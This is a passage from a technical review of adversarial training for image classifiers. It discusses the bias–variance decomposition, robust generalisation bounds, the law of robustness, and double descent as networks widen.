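The mismatch disappeared when Yu and colleagues moved the same problem to 20 dimensions, with 200 training points. Variance rose and then fell, and all four findings held. They conclude that a good model of adversarial training has to be high-dimensional. Part of the reason may be that the attack was also much stronger relative to the distance between the classes. The range of radii stayed the same, but shifting every coordinate by ε moves a point towards the true boundary by ε√d in d dimensions, which is 1.4ε in two dimensions and 4.5ε in 20.

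Yu and colleagues nearly reproduced this pattern with a linear model, adversarial logistic regression. They trained it on 100 examples from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. They also tried data with 99 weak features and one "robust" feature, which is hard for an attacker to change but agrees with the label only 95% of the time. In both cases, however, bias fell slightly before it rose. They attribute this to the simplicity of the data, since the best possible classifier is already linear and a small radius does not make the boundary qualitatively wrong.

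| Model | Bias rises throughout | Variance rises, then falls | Variance peaks near threshold | Bias dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 2 dimensions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Boxes, 20 dimensions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression, two Gaussian clouds | Not quite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression, one robust feature | Not quite | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(In one sentence on the two-dimensional boxes, the paper lists the dominance of bias as the property that fails. This is a slip for the peak near the threshold, as its table shows.)

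### How regularisation can raise variance

The logistic regression result is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the regularisation argument, because adversarial training of a linear model is regularisation, yet variance still rose before it fell. A result by Ribeiro and colleagues helps explain why. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, adversarial training fits the data perfectly at every radius up to a threshold, then abruptly ceases to, whereas ridge regression loses the perfect fit as soon as its penalty is above zero. At a large enough radius, adversarial training sets all the weights to zero.

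A toy calculation shows what this does to bias and variance. Let the model have a single weight w and predict w·x, and let the true relation be y = x. Each training set has just one example, which is equally likely to be at x = 0.8 or x = 1.2. Adversarial training minimises |y − wx| + ε|w|. For w between 0 and 1 this equals x − w(x − ε), so the best weight is 1 if ε is below x and 0 if it is above. For a test input of 1, whose true value is also 1, the results are:

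| Radius | Weights from the two training sets | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bias rises throughout, and variance peaks where one training set has crossed its threshold and the other has not. The model has only one weight, so its decision boundary does not become jagged. Regularisation alone can therefore produce a peak in variance near the interpolation threshold.

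Yu and colleagues offer a similar but broader interpretation, in which widening a network increases its effective complexity and raising ε reduces it. Their curves for ε therefore look like the earlier curves for width in reverse. In both cases variance is highest near the point where the model can just fit its data.

However, the linear account fails in the range of ε that matters most. In overparameterised linear regression, the solution and its bias stay the same until ε reaches the threshold. In deep networks, bias rises as soon as ε increases from zero, while the network still fits its whole training set.

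### Which remedies cut bias and which cut variance?

If most of the clean error is bias, remedies that reduce only variance can't lower it much. According to Yu and colleagues, early stopping reduces only variance. At a radius of 8/255, they also found that adversarial pre-training, which starts from a network already adversarially trained on other data, mainly reduced bias. Additional unlabelled images substantially reduced both bias and variance, and combining them with pre-training reduced bias further.

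Wider networks helped less. Yu and colleagues varied the width factor of a Wide ResNet-28 from 1 to 20. Bias fell, but only marginally beyond a certain width. Variance rose until the network could fit its perturbed training set, at a width factor of about 4, and then stayed roughly level. In standard training, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that variance fell again as networks got wider. Rice and colleagues found that the lowest robust test error kept falling as networks grew, so width may matter more for robustness than for clean error.

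Yu and colleagues suspected that increasing depth would be a better way to reduce bias. Their evidence came from standard training, where Yang and colleagues found that deeper networks had lower bias and slightly higher variance (by around 0.01).

### Bias and variance under attack

These curves all show error on clean images, but the robust generalisation gap and robust overfitting concern attacked images. Yu and colleagues therefore defined an adversarial version of the bias–variance decomposition. They attack each trained network separately, so the same test image gets a different perturbation for each network. Adversarial variance is the spread of the resulting predictions, and adversarial bias is the squared error of their average. The two again add up to the mean squared error under attack.

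The bias and variance curves change shape as the test attack gets stronger. Networks trained at larger radii have higher bias on clean or slightly perturbed test images, but lower bias under strong attacks, because networks trained at small radii all fail there. Variance rises and then falls with training radius when the test attack is weak or absent, and falls steadily when it is strong. Bias is larger than variance at every attack radius.

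Ordinary bias is the error that would remain after averaging many models' predictions. Adversarial bias cannot be interpreted in quite the same way, because the adversarial decomposition uses a separate worst-case perturbation for each model, while an attacker facing the average would have to choose one perturbation for all of them. If two networks are vulnerable to different perturbations, their average could be more robust than the adversarial bias suggests.

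Lee and Chung (2025) later used adversarial variance to study robust overfitting in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. They trained ResNet-18 "student" networks on CIFAR-10 to imitate larger robust "teacher" networks. With two of the teachers, the students had adversarial variances of 0.006 and 0.027, and their robust accuracy ended within 0.2 points of its peak. With two others, the variances were 0.083 and 0.306, and robust accuracy fell from its peak by 5.4 and 7.0 points. Giving more weight to images on which the teacher was less certain under attack cut the variance from 0.083 to 0.039 and the fall in accuracy from 5.4 to 0.9 points.

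Lee and Chung conclude that high variance causes robust overfitting. When they gradually mixed the true labels into one teacher's outputs, variance and overfitting increased together, which is better evidence than a comparison of four teachers. But they used the cross-entropy version of variance, which grows when disagreeing networks are also confident. A more confident teacher could therefore raise both variance and overfitting without one causing the other. The students also learned from a teacher's probabilities, which plain adversarial training does not provide.

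Robust overfitting may have more to do with variance, even though the loss of clean accuracy comes mostly from bias. That would fit the effect of early stopping. Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting was strongest at a radius of around 10/255, and Yu and colleagues found that clean variance on a newly collected set of CIFAR-10 test images fell after 10/255. This similarity may also point to variance, but it could easily be a coincidence, because the two studies used different networks and training sets, and adversarial variance under strong attacks has no such peak.

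Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, also attribute robust overfitting to growing variance, but they define variance as the spread of a network's weights due to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, weighted by the curvature of the loss. Their result is about training dynamics, so it does not confirm the measurements made across training sets.

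### Description or explanation?

The bias–variance decomposition is an identity, so it holds whatever causes the error. Saying that clean error is high because bias is high therefore only restates that networks trained on different samples make the same mistakes. The decomposition can still rule out explanations, as it did with the two-dimensional boxes, and show which part of the error a remedy affects.

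Yu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training causes the high bias by imposing a strong implicit regularisation, meaning that it favours certain functions among all those that fit the data, even though the objective contains no separate penalty. Citing only the high bias as evidence for this would be circular. The curvature measurements give the explanation some independent support, since they show that adversarially trained networks are unusually close to linear near the data. But nobody has shown how much bias this smoothness causes, or which correct distinctions between clean images it prevents a network from learning.

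Bias here also depends on the amount of training data, so it isn't a fixed limit on what the network can represent. The formula averages predictions over training sets of a given size, and with more data that average can move closer to the truth. The unlabelled images reduced bias considerably, so some of the measured bias comes from a shortage of data. The split-sample method makes the shortage worse, because each network learns from only 25,000 images. Networks trained on all 50,000 would probably have lower bias, and since they would have more images to fit, their variance might peak at a smaller radius.

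Bias also depends on the test images. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and similar corruptions, adversarial training at a small radius gave lower bias and variance than standard training, and bias rose only at larger radii. A preference for smooth functions may therefore help on corrupted images even though it hurts on clean ones.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) raise a different objection in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They suggest, briefly and cautiously, that the curve over ε might have more to do with the trade-off between robustness and accuracy than with double descent as usually understood, which concerns model complexity. The objection is reasonable, because widening a network changes the model but not the task, while changing ε gives the network a new objective. Bias could rise with ε simply because the best robust classifier moves further from the best clean one.

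That trade-off doesn't explain why variance rises and then falls, or why it peaks near the interpolation threshold. Dong and colleagues' theory is more relevant to variance. They argue that a perturbed image may no longer fully match its original label, so adversarial training in effect adds label noise, and more of it at larger radii. Yang and colleagues had already found that random labels increase variance in standard training, so the added noise would account for the rise. Variance could then start to fall when the network can no longer fit all its perturbed images, because it would also stop fitting some of the noise.

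## Do generalisation bounds predict the gap?

Measuring bias and variance requires test images. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far test error can exceed training error, using only the training set and some property of the model or the training procedure. Most bounds have the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term + confidence term

and hold with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the random choice of training set. The confidence term is usually small. In the version that Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use, it comes to about 1.8 percentage points for 50,000 images at 95% probability. The complexity term has to cover the rest, which is a lot for adversarial training. Yin and colleagues cite a network with 96% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on attacked test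 images.

To explain this gap, the complexity term would have to be much larger for adversarial training than for standard training.

### Fitting random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each training example zᵢ to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with the signs, and average the result over many rounds of tosses:

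R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ) ]

R is 0 for a class with only one function, because the signs cancel out on average, and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1. For losses between 0 and 1, the complexity term in the bound is 2R. In the robust version, h is the worst-case loss within the perturbation radius.

For a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack, the worst-case margin is y(x·θ) − ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Putting this margin into the definition of R adds the term −ε‖θ‖₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ. A sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the new term is about ε‖θ‖₁/√n. If the class contains every weight vector of Euclidean length up to W, then ‖θ‖₁ can be as large as W√d, where d is the number of input values. This happens when all the weights are equally large. The result is

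R(attacked) ≤ R(clean) + εW√(d/n)

Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches this up to a constant factor, so the dependence on d is real. The dependence disappears if the class limits ‖θ‖₁ instead of ‖θ‖₂. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to attacks in any ℓp norm and works out when a dimension term appears.

The factor of √d may add little to the bound for images, because the clean term usually grows with dimension too. The clean term is at most WB/√n, where B is the greatest Euclidean length of any input, and images with more pixels are longer vectors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so √d is about 55. If pixel values are typically about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has a length of about 28, while ε√d at a radius of 8/255 is about 1.7. The attack then raises the bound by only about 6%.

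Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits at resolutions of 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. The robust generalisation gap widened as the number of pixels grew, which agrees with the formula. However, they kept the Euclidean length of each image constant, so the pixels in the largest images were only about a quarter as bright as those in the smallest. Relative to the pixel values, the same ε was therefore about four times as large in the largest images, so the experiment doesn't show that higher resolution alone makes robust generalisation harder.

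### From linear models to deep networks

Deep networks have no closed formula for the worst perturbation, which makes their robust complexity harder to bound. The standard proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite "cover", a set of representatives chosen so that every network in the class behaves much like one of them. The proof builds the cover layer by layer and treats the inputs to each layer as fixed, but under attack those inputs change because the worst perturbation depends on the weights of every layer.

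Earlier proofs avoided this problem, but according to *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), they either bounded a substitute for the robust loss or gave bounds for deep networks that were looser than the standard ones by a factor of at least √m or √d, where m is the width of the network. A reader could easily have taken that factor for an explanation of the robust generalisation gap.

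Xiao and colleagues removed it with a cover that works for all permitted perturbations at once. Their proof compares the worst-case losses of two networks on the same picture. Take the network with the higher worst-case loss, and apply its worst perturbation to both. The other network's loss there can't exceed its own worst case, so the two networks' ordinary losses at that input differ by at least as much as their worst-case losses do. A cover that is accurate at every permitted input is therefore accurate for the worst-case loss too. For an ℓ∞ attack on a network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), the bound is roughly

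robust gap ≲ (B + ε√d) / (γ√n) · ∏ sᵢ · ( Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here sᵢ is the most that layer i can stretch its input, and aᵢ is the sum of the absolute weights in that layer. An attacked training example counts as an error unless the right class wins by more than the margin γ. Setting ε to zero gives a leading bound for standard training. Under attack, only B changes, to B + ε√d, the same 6% increase as before. Xiao and colleagues conclude that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical."

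PAC-Bayes bounds lead to much the same conclusion by another route. They add random noise to the trained weights and measure how far the resulting distribution is from one chosen before training. A network that tolerates a lot of noise in its weights can have a small complexity term. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, set out the standard bound and two robust ones side by side. For a network with k layers of h units, the complexity term of the standard bound is of order

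(B/γ) · √( k²h · ln(kh) · Φ / n )

where Φ depends only on the sizes of the weight matrices. The first robust version changed B to B + ε for ℓ2 attacks and also multiplied Φ by a factor that grew with the weights. A later proof removed that factor, which left only the change from B to B + ε. For a picture of length 28 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, that is an increase of less than 2%.

A third result does not depend on network architecture. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for the class of all functions whose steepness stays below some limit, the Rademacher complexity of the robust squared loss is at most twice that of the clean squared loss, whatever the radius.

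In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) argues that it is counter-intuitive for the difference between robust and standard complexity to grow with depth and width, and derives a bound on that difference that depends on neither. In Chu's classification experiments, the difference did not grow sharply with depth, width or data dimension.

Better proofs have thus removed most of the penalty that capacity bounds seemed to predict. But these comparisons hold the weights and the margin fixed. Adversarial training could still produce a much larger bound if it led to larger weights or smaller margins, so the theory can explain the gap only when combined with measurements of both in trained networks.

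### Can a loose bound still rank networks correctly?

The usual objection to these bounds is that they are far too loose. In a network of ten layers, each of which can double the length of its input, the product of the sᵢ is 1,024. Dividing by √50,000 gives about 4.6, which would mean a gap of up to 460 percentage points even before the other factors. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, such a bound is vacuous. One reason the bounds are loose is that Rademacher complexity concerns the worst function in a class, which training may never find. Networks that can fit random labels have nearly the highest possible complexity unless the analysis restricts their weights.

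Yin and colleagues reply that bounds that account for margins "tend to match the experimental results" in standard training. A bound may give the wrong number and still be higher for networks with larger gaps.

If large weights cause the robust generalisation gap, penalising them should narrow it. Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty narrowed the gap on MNIST, both for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network. Jin and colleagues used their own PAC-Bayes bound to derive a penalty on correlations between weights, and report that it improved robustness on several datasets and architectures. These results suggest that the quantities in the bounds have some influence on the gap.

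On CIFAR-10, however, Rice and colleagues found that strong weight penalties removed robust overfitting only by raising training error until it matched test error. This is consistent with the bounds, which limit only the difference between the two errors. But the bounds are a poor guide to the best robust model, because a model that fails equally on training and test images has no gap.

### Stability and the kinks in the loss

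Capacity bounds depend on the set of functions a model can represent, while stability bounds depend on the algorithm that chooses among them. Stability can be measured by training a network twice with the same random choices, but replacing one training example the second time. If the average loss on any input differs by at most some amount between the two runs, the expected generalisation gap is no greater than that amount.

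One way to bound the generalisation gap for standard training by SGD is to compare two runs whose training sets of n examples differ in a single example. If the loss is smooth and convex in the weights and the steps are small, the runs do not move further apart when both take a step on the same example. They separate only when they reach the example that differs, which happens in about one step out of n. The expected gap is at most 2G²S/n, where G is the largest possible gradient norm and S is the sum of all the step sizes. The gap therefore stays small even in a long run if the training set is large enough.

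In adversarial training, the two runs can move apart on every example, because their weights differ slightly and the attacker may therefore perturb the same image differently. The simplest case is the penalty ε|w| for a model with a single weight w. The attacker switches direction as w crosses zero, so the slope of the penalty jumps from −ε to +ε. Two runs on either side of zero therefore get gradients that differ by 2ε, however close their weights are.

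In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng dealt with these kinks by using a general stability bound for non-smooth losses. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, objected that this bound doesn't contain ε. It is therefore the same at a radius of 16/255 as at a radius near zero, where adversarial training is almost standard training. Their own bound for convex losses is

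expected robust gap ≤ G · (2Kε + 2G/n) · S

where K measures how quickly the gradient with respect to the weights changes when the input changes. At ε = 0, this is the standard bound. The new term, 2GKεS, grows with the radius and with training time, and more data does not reduce it. It would disappear if the worst perturbation always shifted smoothly as the weights changed, but nothing guarantees this for neural networks.

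This gives a possible account of robust overfitting. The error from incomplete training falls as S grows, at a rate of about D²/S, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The bound on the gap rises in proportion to S. Adding the two gives a curve that falls and then rises, with its lowest point at

S = D / √(2GKε + 2G²/n)

A larger radius moves the lowest point earlier in training, which is an argument for early stopping. Averaging the weights over training also helps in theory, because it halves the bound on the generalisation gap without changing the bound on training error.

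Xiao and colleagues compared this account with training runs at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and radii from 2/255 to 10/255. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as the theory predicts. The bound keeps rising with the radius, but Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting peaked at around 10/255 and then weakened.

The theory predicts the effect of the learning rate poorly. In the 200-epoch schedule that Rice and colleagues used, the step sizes add up to 10 units over the first 100 epochs, 0.5 over the next 50 and 0.05 over the last 50. About 95% of their sum, S, therefore accumulates before the learning rate first drops. The bound allows nearly all of the gap to open before that drop, but robust overfitting starts after it. Wang and colleagues saw no robust overfitting by the end of training when they kept the learning rate high.

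The formula's prediction about data is also doubtful. As n grows, its best stopping point approaches a fixed value, which implies that robust overfitting should remain even with unlimited data. But for networks with bounded weights, the capacity bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough data the gap must be smaller than the stability bound allows. Rice and colleagues' learning curve also became roughly flat when they added 500,000 images. Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains ε and does not shrink with n, but it applies to the distance between two sets of weights, and networks with different weights can have the same error.

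Changing the algorithm gives a more direct test of whether the kinks matter. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) presents a training method that is designed to stay stable despite them and that reduced robust overfitting in practice. So instability may well contribute to robust overfitting, even though the bound is wrong about when it occurs. The earlier bounds also don't account for the data distribution. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) gives bounds that include information about it, grow with the radius and also cover standard training.

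### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how steep a function must be to fit noisy training data. They measured steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that produced it. A function with a small Lipschitz constant is robust, because a small perturbation cannot change its output much.

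Suppose that the labels contain random noise, and that a model with p parameters achieves a training error clearly below the noise level. It must have fitted some of the noise. The law of robustness is that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

√(nd/p)

A model with about n parameters can usually fit n labels, but its Lipschitz constant will be around √d or more. To keep the constant from growing with d, the model needs about n·d parameters.

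The proof counts functions. If high-dimensional data are spread out in the way Gaussian data are (a property called isoperimetry), a function with Lipschitz constant λ is nearly constant over almost all of the data. Such a function can't easily match random labels of +1 and −1. The probability that one fixed function matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/λ²). A smooth family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/λ²), which is tiny unless p ≥ nd/λ². Solving this inequality for λ gives the law.

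About n·d parameters are also enough. The model can be a sum of smooth bumps, one at each training point, with a height equal to that point's label. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, so n bumps take n(d + 1).

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real data, though they call the exercise "highly speculative". For MNIST's 60,000 training images, the law requires one to ten million parameters if the data have between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, rather than one for each of the 784 pixels. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. Bubeck and Sellke consider the law more accurate than the old rule of one parameter per example, because the law's predicted range overlaps with the upper part of the range over which robust accuracy rose. However,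 the jump to 90% is closer to the old rule's 60,000. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

The law could also help explain robust overfitting. If training stops before a network fits the noise, the network does not have to become steep, and Bubeck and Sellke take the success of early stopping as support for this. The explanation would also fit the late stage of Rice and colleagues' runs, where clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, since a steep function can still classify unperturbed images correctly. But the law connects only training error, model size and steepness, and Bubeck and Sellke call its relation to robust test error a "fantastic open problem".

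In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the assumption about how the data are spread. For any bounded data, they prove a weaker lower bound of order √(n/p), and another of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. The second bound is weak for images. With 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 1.01 if d is 784, and only about 3 if the effective dimension is 10.

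More and colleagues took up the open problem in 2026. Their starting point is that no model can predict random noise in new labels, so its mean squared test error is at least the noise variance σ². If the model's Lipschitz constant is λ, an attack of radius ε can move its output by at most λε. For a model that fits its clean training data perfectly, this gives

robust gap ≥ σ² − (λε)²

If σ² is 0.04 and λε is 0.1, for instance, the gap in squared loss is at least 0.03. A smooth model that has memorised noise must therefore have a robust generalisation gap.

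Across all functions below a given steepness, More and colleagues recover the same n^(1/d) bound as Wu and colleagues. For functions with a small robust loss, the required steepness also depends on the radius ε. At a fixed radius, it levels off at a value proportional to 1/ε as n increases. These results concern squared loss, and More and colleagues did no experiments.

Their inequality does not explain why the gap is wider under attack. The guaranteed gap is σ² at ε = 0 and shrinks as the radius grows. The noise that produces it is equally present in standard training.

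## Does double descent appear when an adversarially trained model gets larger?

The law of robustness and double descent are both reasons to think that large models might do well under attack. We can test this directly by training networks of increasing width on perturbed images and measuring how robust test error changes.

### Wider networks

Rice and colleagues adversarially trained Wide ResNets of depth 28 on CIFAR-10, with width factors up to 20, the largest their hardware could run. The robust test error of the fully trained networks followed a double-descent curve. It rose with width among the smaller networks, then fell and was still falling at the largest width. The lowest robust test error during each run also kept falling as the networks grew.

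| Width factor | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 |

Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, lowered the final error by 2.6 percentage points, whereas stopping the narrower network early lowered it by 8.2. At every width, the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error had a higher robust training error than the final checkpoint, so the last part of training improved the fit to the training set but raised the robust test error.

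Nakkiran and colleagues treated width and training time as two ways of raising effective model complexity. If that quantity alone determined test error, then beyond the peak, both widening the network and training it longer should reduce the error. In these experiments, widening the network reduced the error, but training longer increased it at every width tested. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena that can occur in the same network. This is a good argument against any single measure of complexity, though the results don't show whether much longer training would bring the error down again.

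The peak also came unexpectedly early. Rice and colleagues saw it well before their networks could fit the perturbed training images, whereas the usual account puts it at the interpolation threshold. (Yu and colleagues' networks could fit their perturbed images from a width factor of about 4, so the threshold seems to depend on the details of training.) The sweep covers one dataset, and its error bars come from the last five epochs of a run rather than from repeated runs, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its overall direction.

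### An activation function that removes the peak

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) repeated the width sweep with two activation functions, the non-linear steps that each unit of a network applies to its input. ReLU, the usual choice, has a kink at zero, while SiLU, which multiplies x by a sigmoid function of x, is smooth. The peak in robust test error appeared with ReLU, but with SiLU the error fell throughout the sweep. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, though at large widths the two activations performed equally well.

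It would be natural to credit the smoothness of SiLU. Singla and colleagues credit its low curvature instead, which they measure by the largest second derivative. For functions with a kink they use the jump in slope. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 support them:

| Activation | Curvature | Robust training accuracy | Final robust test accuracy | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
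| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | 1 | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

LiSHT is smooth but has high curvature, and it overfits more than ReLU. Leaky ReLU, which has a kink but a smaller jump in slope than ReLU, overfits less.

Most of the difference between the rows is in the training accuracy. SiLU narrows the robust generalisation gap from 33 points to 7 mainly because the network fits its training set less well, and with early stopping ReLU is still ahead. In another experiment, Singla and colleagues varied the curvature of a SiLU-like function. As they raised it, the gap went from 1.8 to 38.6 points while final robust test accuracy improved from 45.2% to 50.6%. (SiLU looks better on CIFAR-100, where its final robust accuracy was 24.3% against 18.8% for ReLU, although early stopping brought ReLU up to 25.9%.)

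This may explain why the peak disappears, because the peak occurs where a model can only just fit its training data, and a SiLU network may not fit its data well enough to reach that point. Singla and colleagues describe low curvature as a regulariser and cite earlier work in which well-tuned regularisation removed double descent from standard training. They tried only two activation functions in the width sweep because of the computation required, so only one comparison links curvature to the peak.

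### Linear regression with an exact answer

A width sweep gives one curve for one training recipe, so it is hard to tell which part of the recipe shaped the curve. In a few simple models, researchers can compute the whole curve.

Textbook statistics usually keeps the number of parameters p fixed while the number of examples n grows, so the estimated weights converge and double descent cannot occur. Javanmard and colleagues instead let p and n grow together at a fixed ratio p/n. Each training set is random, but in this limit the fluctuations average out, and the test error converges to a value that depends only on p/n, the radius, the noise level and the size of the true weights.

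Computing that value takes three steps. The closed form for the worst perturbation removes the inner maximisation. A theorem about Gaussian processes then replaces the n × p matrix of random inputs with two random vectors. The remaining problem has five unknown numbers, which a computer can find quickly. The predictions agreed closely with the results of gradient descent on a model with 1,000 parameters.

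Their formula for robust test error is simple enough to use by hand. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance, let s² be the mean squared error on clean test data. The prediction errors are Gaussian, with an average absolute size of √(2/π)·s, or about 0.8s. An ℓ2 attack adds ε‖θ‖ to each absolute error, so the mean squared error under attack is

s² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖s + ε²‖θ‖²

With s = 1, ‖θ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the adversarial error is 1 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 2.05. Two models with the same clean error can therefore differ in robustness if one has a larger weight norm.

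Javanmard and colleagues plotted clean error against p/n and found a double-descent curve at several radii. For small ε the peak was near p/n = 1, as in ordinary regression, and it moved to higher p/n as ε grew. This is probably because when p barely exceeds n, only very large weights fit the data exactly, and the attack penalises large weights. With more parameters, smaller weights can fit the data, so the penalty no longer outweighs the benefit of a perfect fit. Adversarial training at a moderate radius also lowered clean error when parameters outnumbered examples, much as ridge regression would.

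These curves don't show that larger models are better. The lowest error was to the left of the peak, where there were fewer parameters than examples, as it is in ordinary regression with the same model. In a linear model, adding a parameter also adds an input variable, so increasing p makes the learning problem larger.

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) proves that, when the data has many more input features than examples, a ridge penalty that stops the model from fitting its training data exactly can reduce robust error, even without noise. The proof covers both regression and classification, and the paper describes it as the first theoretical result on robust overfitting.

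The formula above shows how this can happen. With twice as many inputs as examples, no noise, and true weights of length 1, the minimum-norm fit captures half of the true weights' squared length on average, so s² and ‖θ‖² are both 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the robust error is 1.02. Multiplying all the fitted weights by 0.8 raises clean error only from 0.50 to 0.52, but lowers ‖θ‖² to 0.32 and the robust error to 0.93. Near the perfect fit, shrinking the weights a little hardly raises clean error and immediately weakens the attack.

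### Random features

To vary a model's size without changing the problem, a theorist needs a model whose number of parameters does not depend on the number of inputs. One such model is the random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the N weights of the second layer, so N can grow while the inputs stay the same. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) extended the exact linear theory to classification and named the random features model as a promising next case.

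*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) solves the regression case, again letting all the dimensions grow in proportion. The data follow a linear rule, y = β·x plus noise, where β has length 1. With almost no attack, the model shows standard double descent. Test error peaks at N = n and is lowest in the limit where N/n goes to infinity.

Under attack, the advantage of very large models disappears:

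- With no label noise and a radius of up to 0.5, robust error is lowest at a finite N somewhat above n. Beyond that, adding parameters makes it worse.
- As the radius grows, the peak moves to larger N/n, as in linear regression.
- At a radius of 1 or more, robust error rises to a peak and then falls, but never gets back below its value for a tiny model.
- With a weak attack (ε = 0.1) and at least 100 examples per input, robust error in one setting rises over the whole range of N.

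Making a model larger can affect clean and robust error differently because only robust error depends on how steep the function is. For a random features model, as for a linear one, the attack adds roughly ε times the function's steepness at that input to the absolute error. Clean error depends only on the distance between the prediction and the right answer, which extra features help to reduce. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a smaller model that fits its training points with small errors may have a lower Lipschitz constant than a larger one that fits them exactly. They see no conflict with the law of robustness, which concerns how many parameters a model needs to fit its data smoothly, not whether it should fit them.

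At large radii, even a model that has learned β exactly can have a higher robust error than one that always predicts zero. With noise variance 0.5 and ε = 1, the formula for linear models gives the exact model a robust error of 0.5 + 1.13 + 1 = 2.63, while predicting zero gives 1.5. The attacker can move an input along β, which changes the right answer by up to 1 while the label stays the same. More data or a better choice of N would not make the true rule a good predictor under that attack. Hassani and Javanmard call it somewhat surprising that the trained model does worse than predicting zero, but this result is weaker evidence against excess parameters than the results at small radii.

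Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, address this problem by computing exact error rates for consistent attacks, which leave the true score of the input unchanged, alongside the usual robust error. Their model has p observed features and d hidden variables that determine the label, and its training problem is equivalent to that of a random features model.

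The effect of extra parameters depended on the error measure and the regime. More parameters could improve robustness overall while making the model more vulnerable on some inputs, and these trends could reverse when p became extremely large. Part of the benefit has a geometric explanation. If the attacker can perturb only the d hidden variables, the model can put weight on the other p − d directions, which makes its outputs larger on average without making them more sensitive to the attack. The attacker can then succeed on fewer inputs. An attacker who could perturb the observed features directly would not be limited in this way.

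### Why do deep networks keep improving?

In the sweeps by Rice and colleagues and by Singla and colleagues, deep networks got more robust as they got wider, well past the point where the random features model would often have got worse. Hassani and Javanmard cite a conflicting study of wide networks, in which clean accuracy improved with width but predictions often became less stable under perturbation. Still, large networks had the best robust error in both sweeps, and several of the theory's assumptions could explain why its predictions differ from the sweep results.

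The most important difference between random features models and deep networks is probably that the former have a fixed first layer. Widening a random features model adds more features, but training cannot make any of them less sensitive to the attack. A deep network can learn its features, so extra width gives it more room to find ones that change little under perturbation. Wilson considers this ability to learn features what mainly distinguishes neural networks from other models. The explanation is plausible, but a proper test would compare fixed and learned features at the same widths under the same attack.

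Label noise worsens the conflict, because a flexible model fits the noise and the attack then magnifies the resulting errors. But cleaner labels alone would not remove it. In the random features model, excess parameters raised robust error even with noiseless labels, and the ridge result for linear models also concerns noiseless data.

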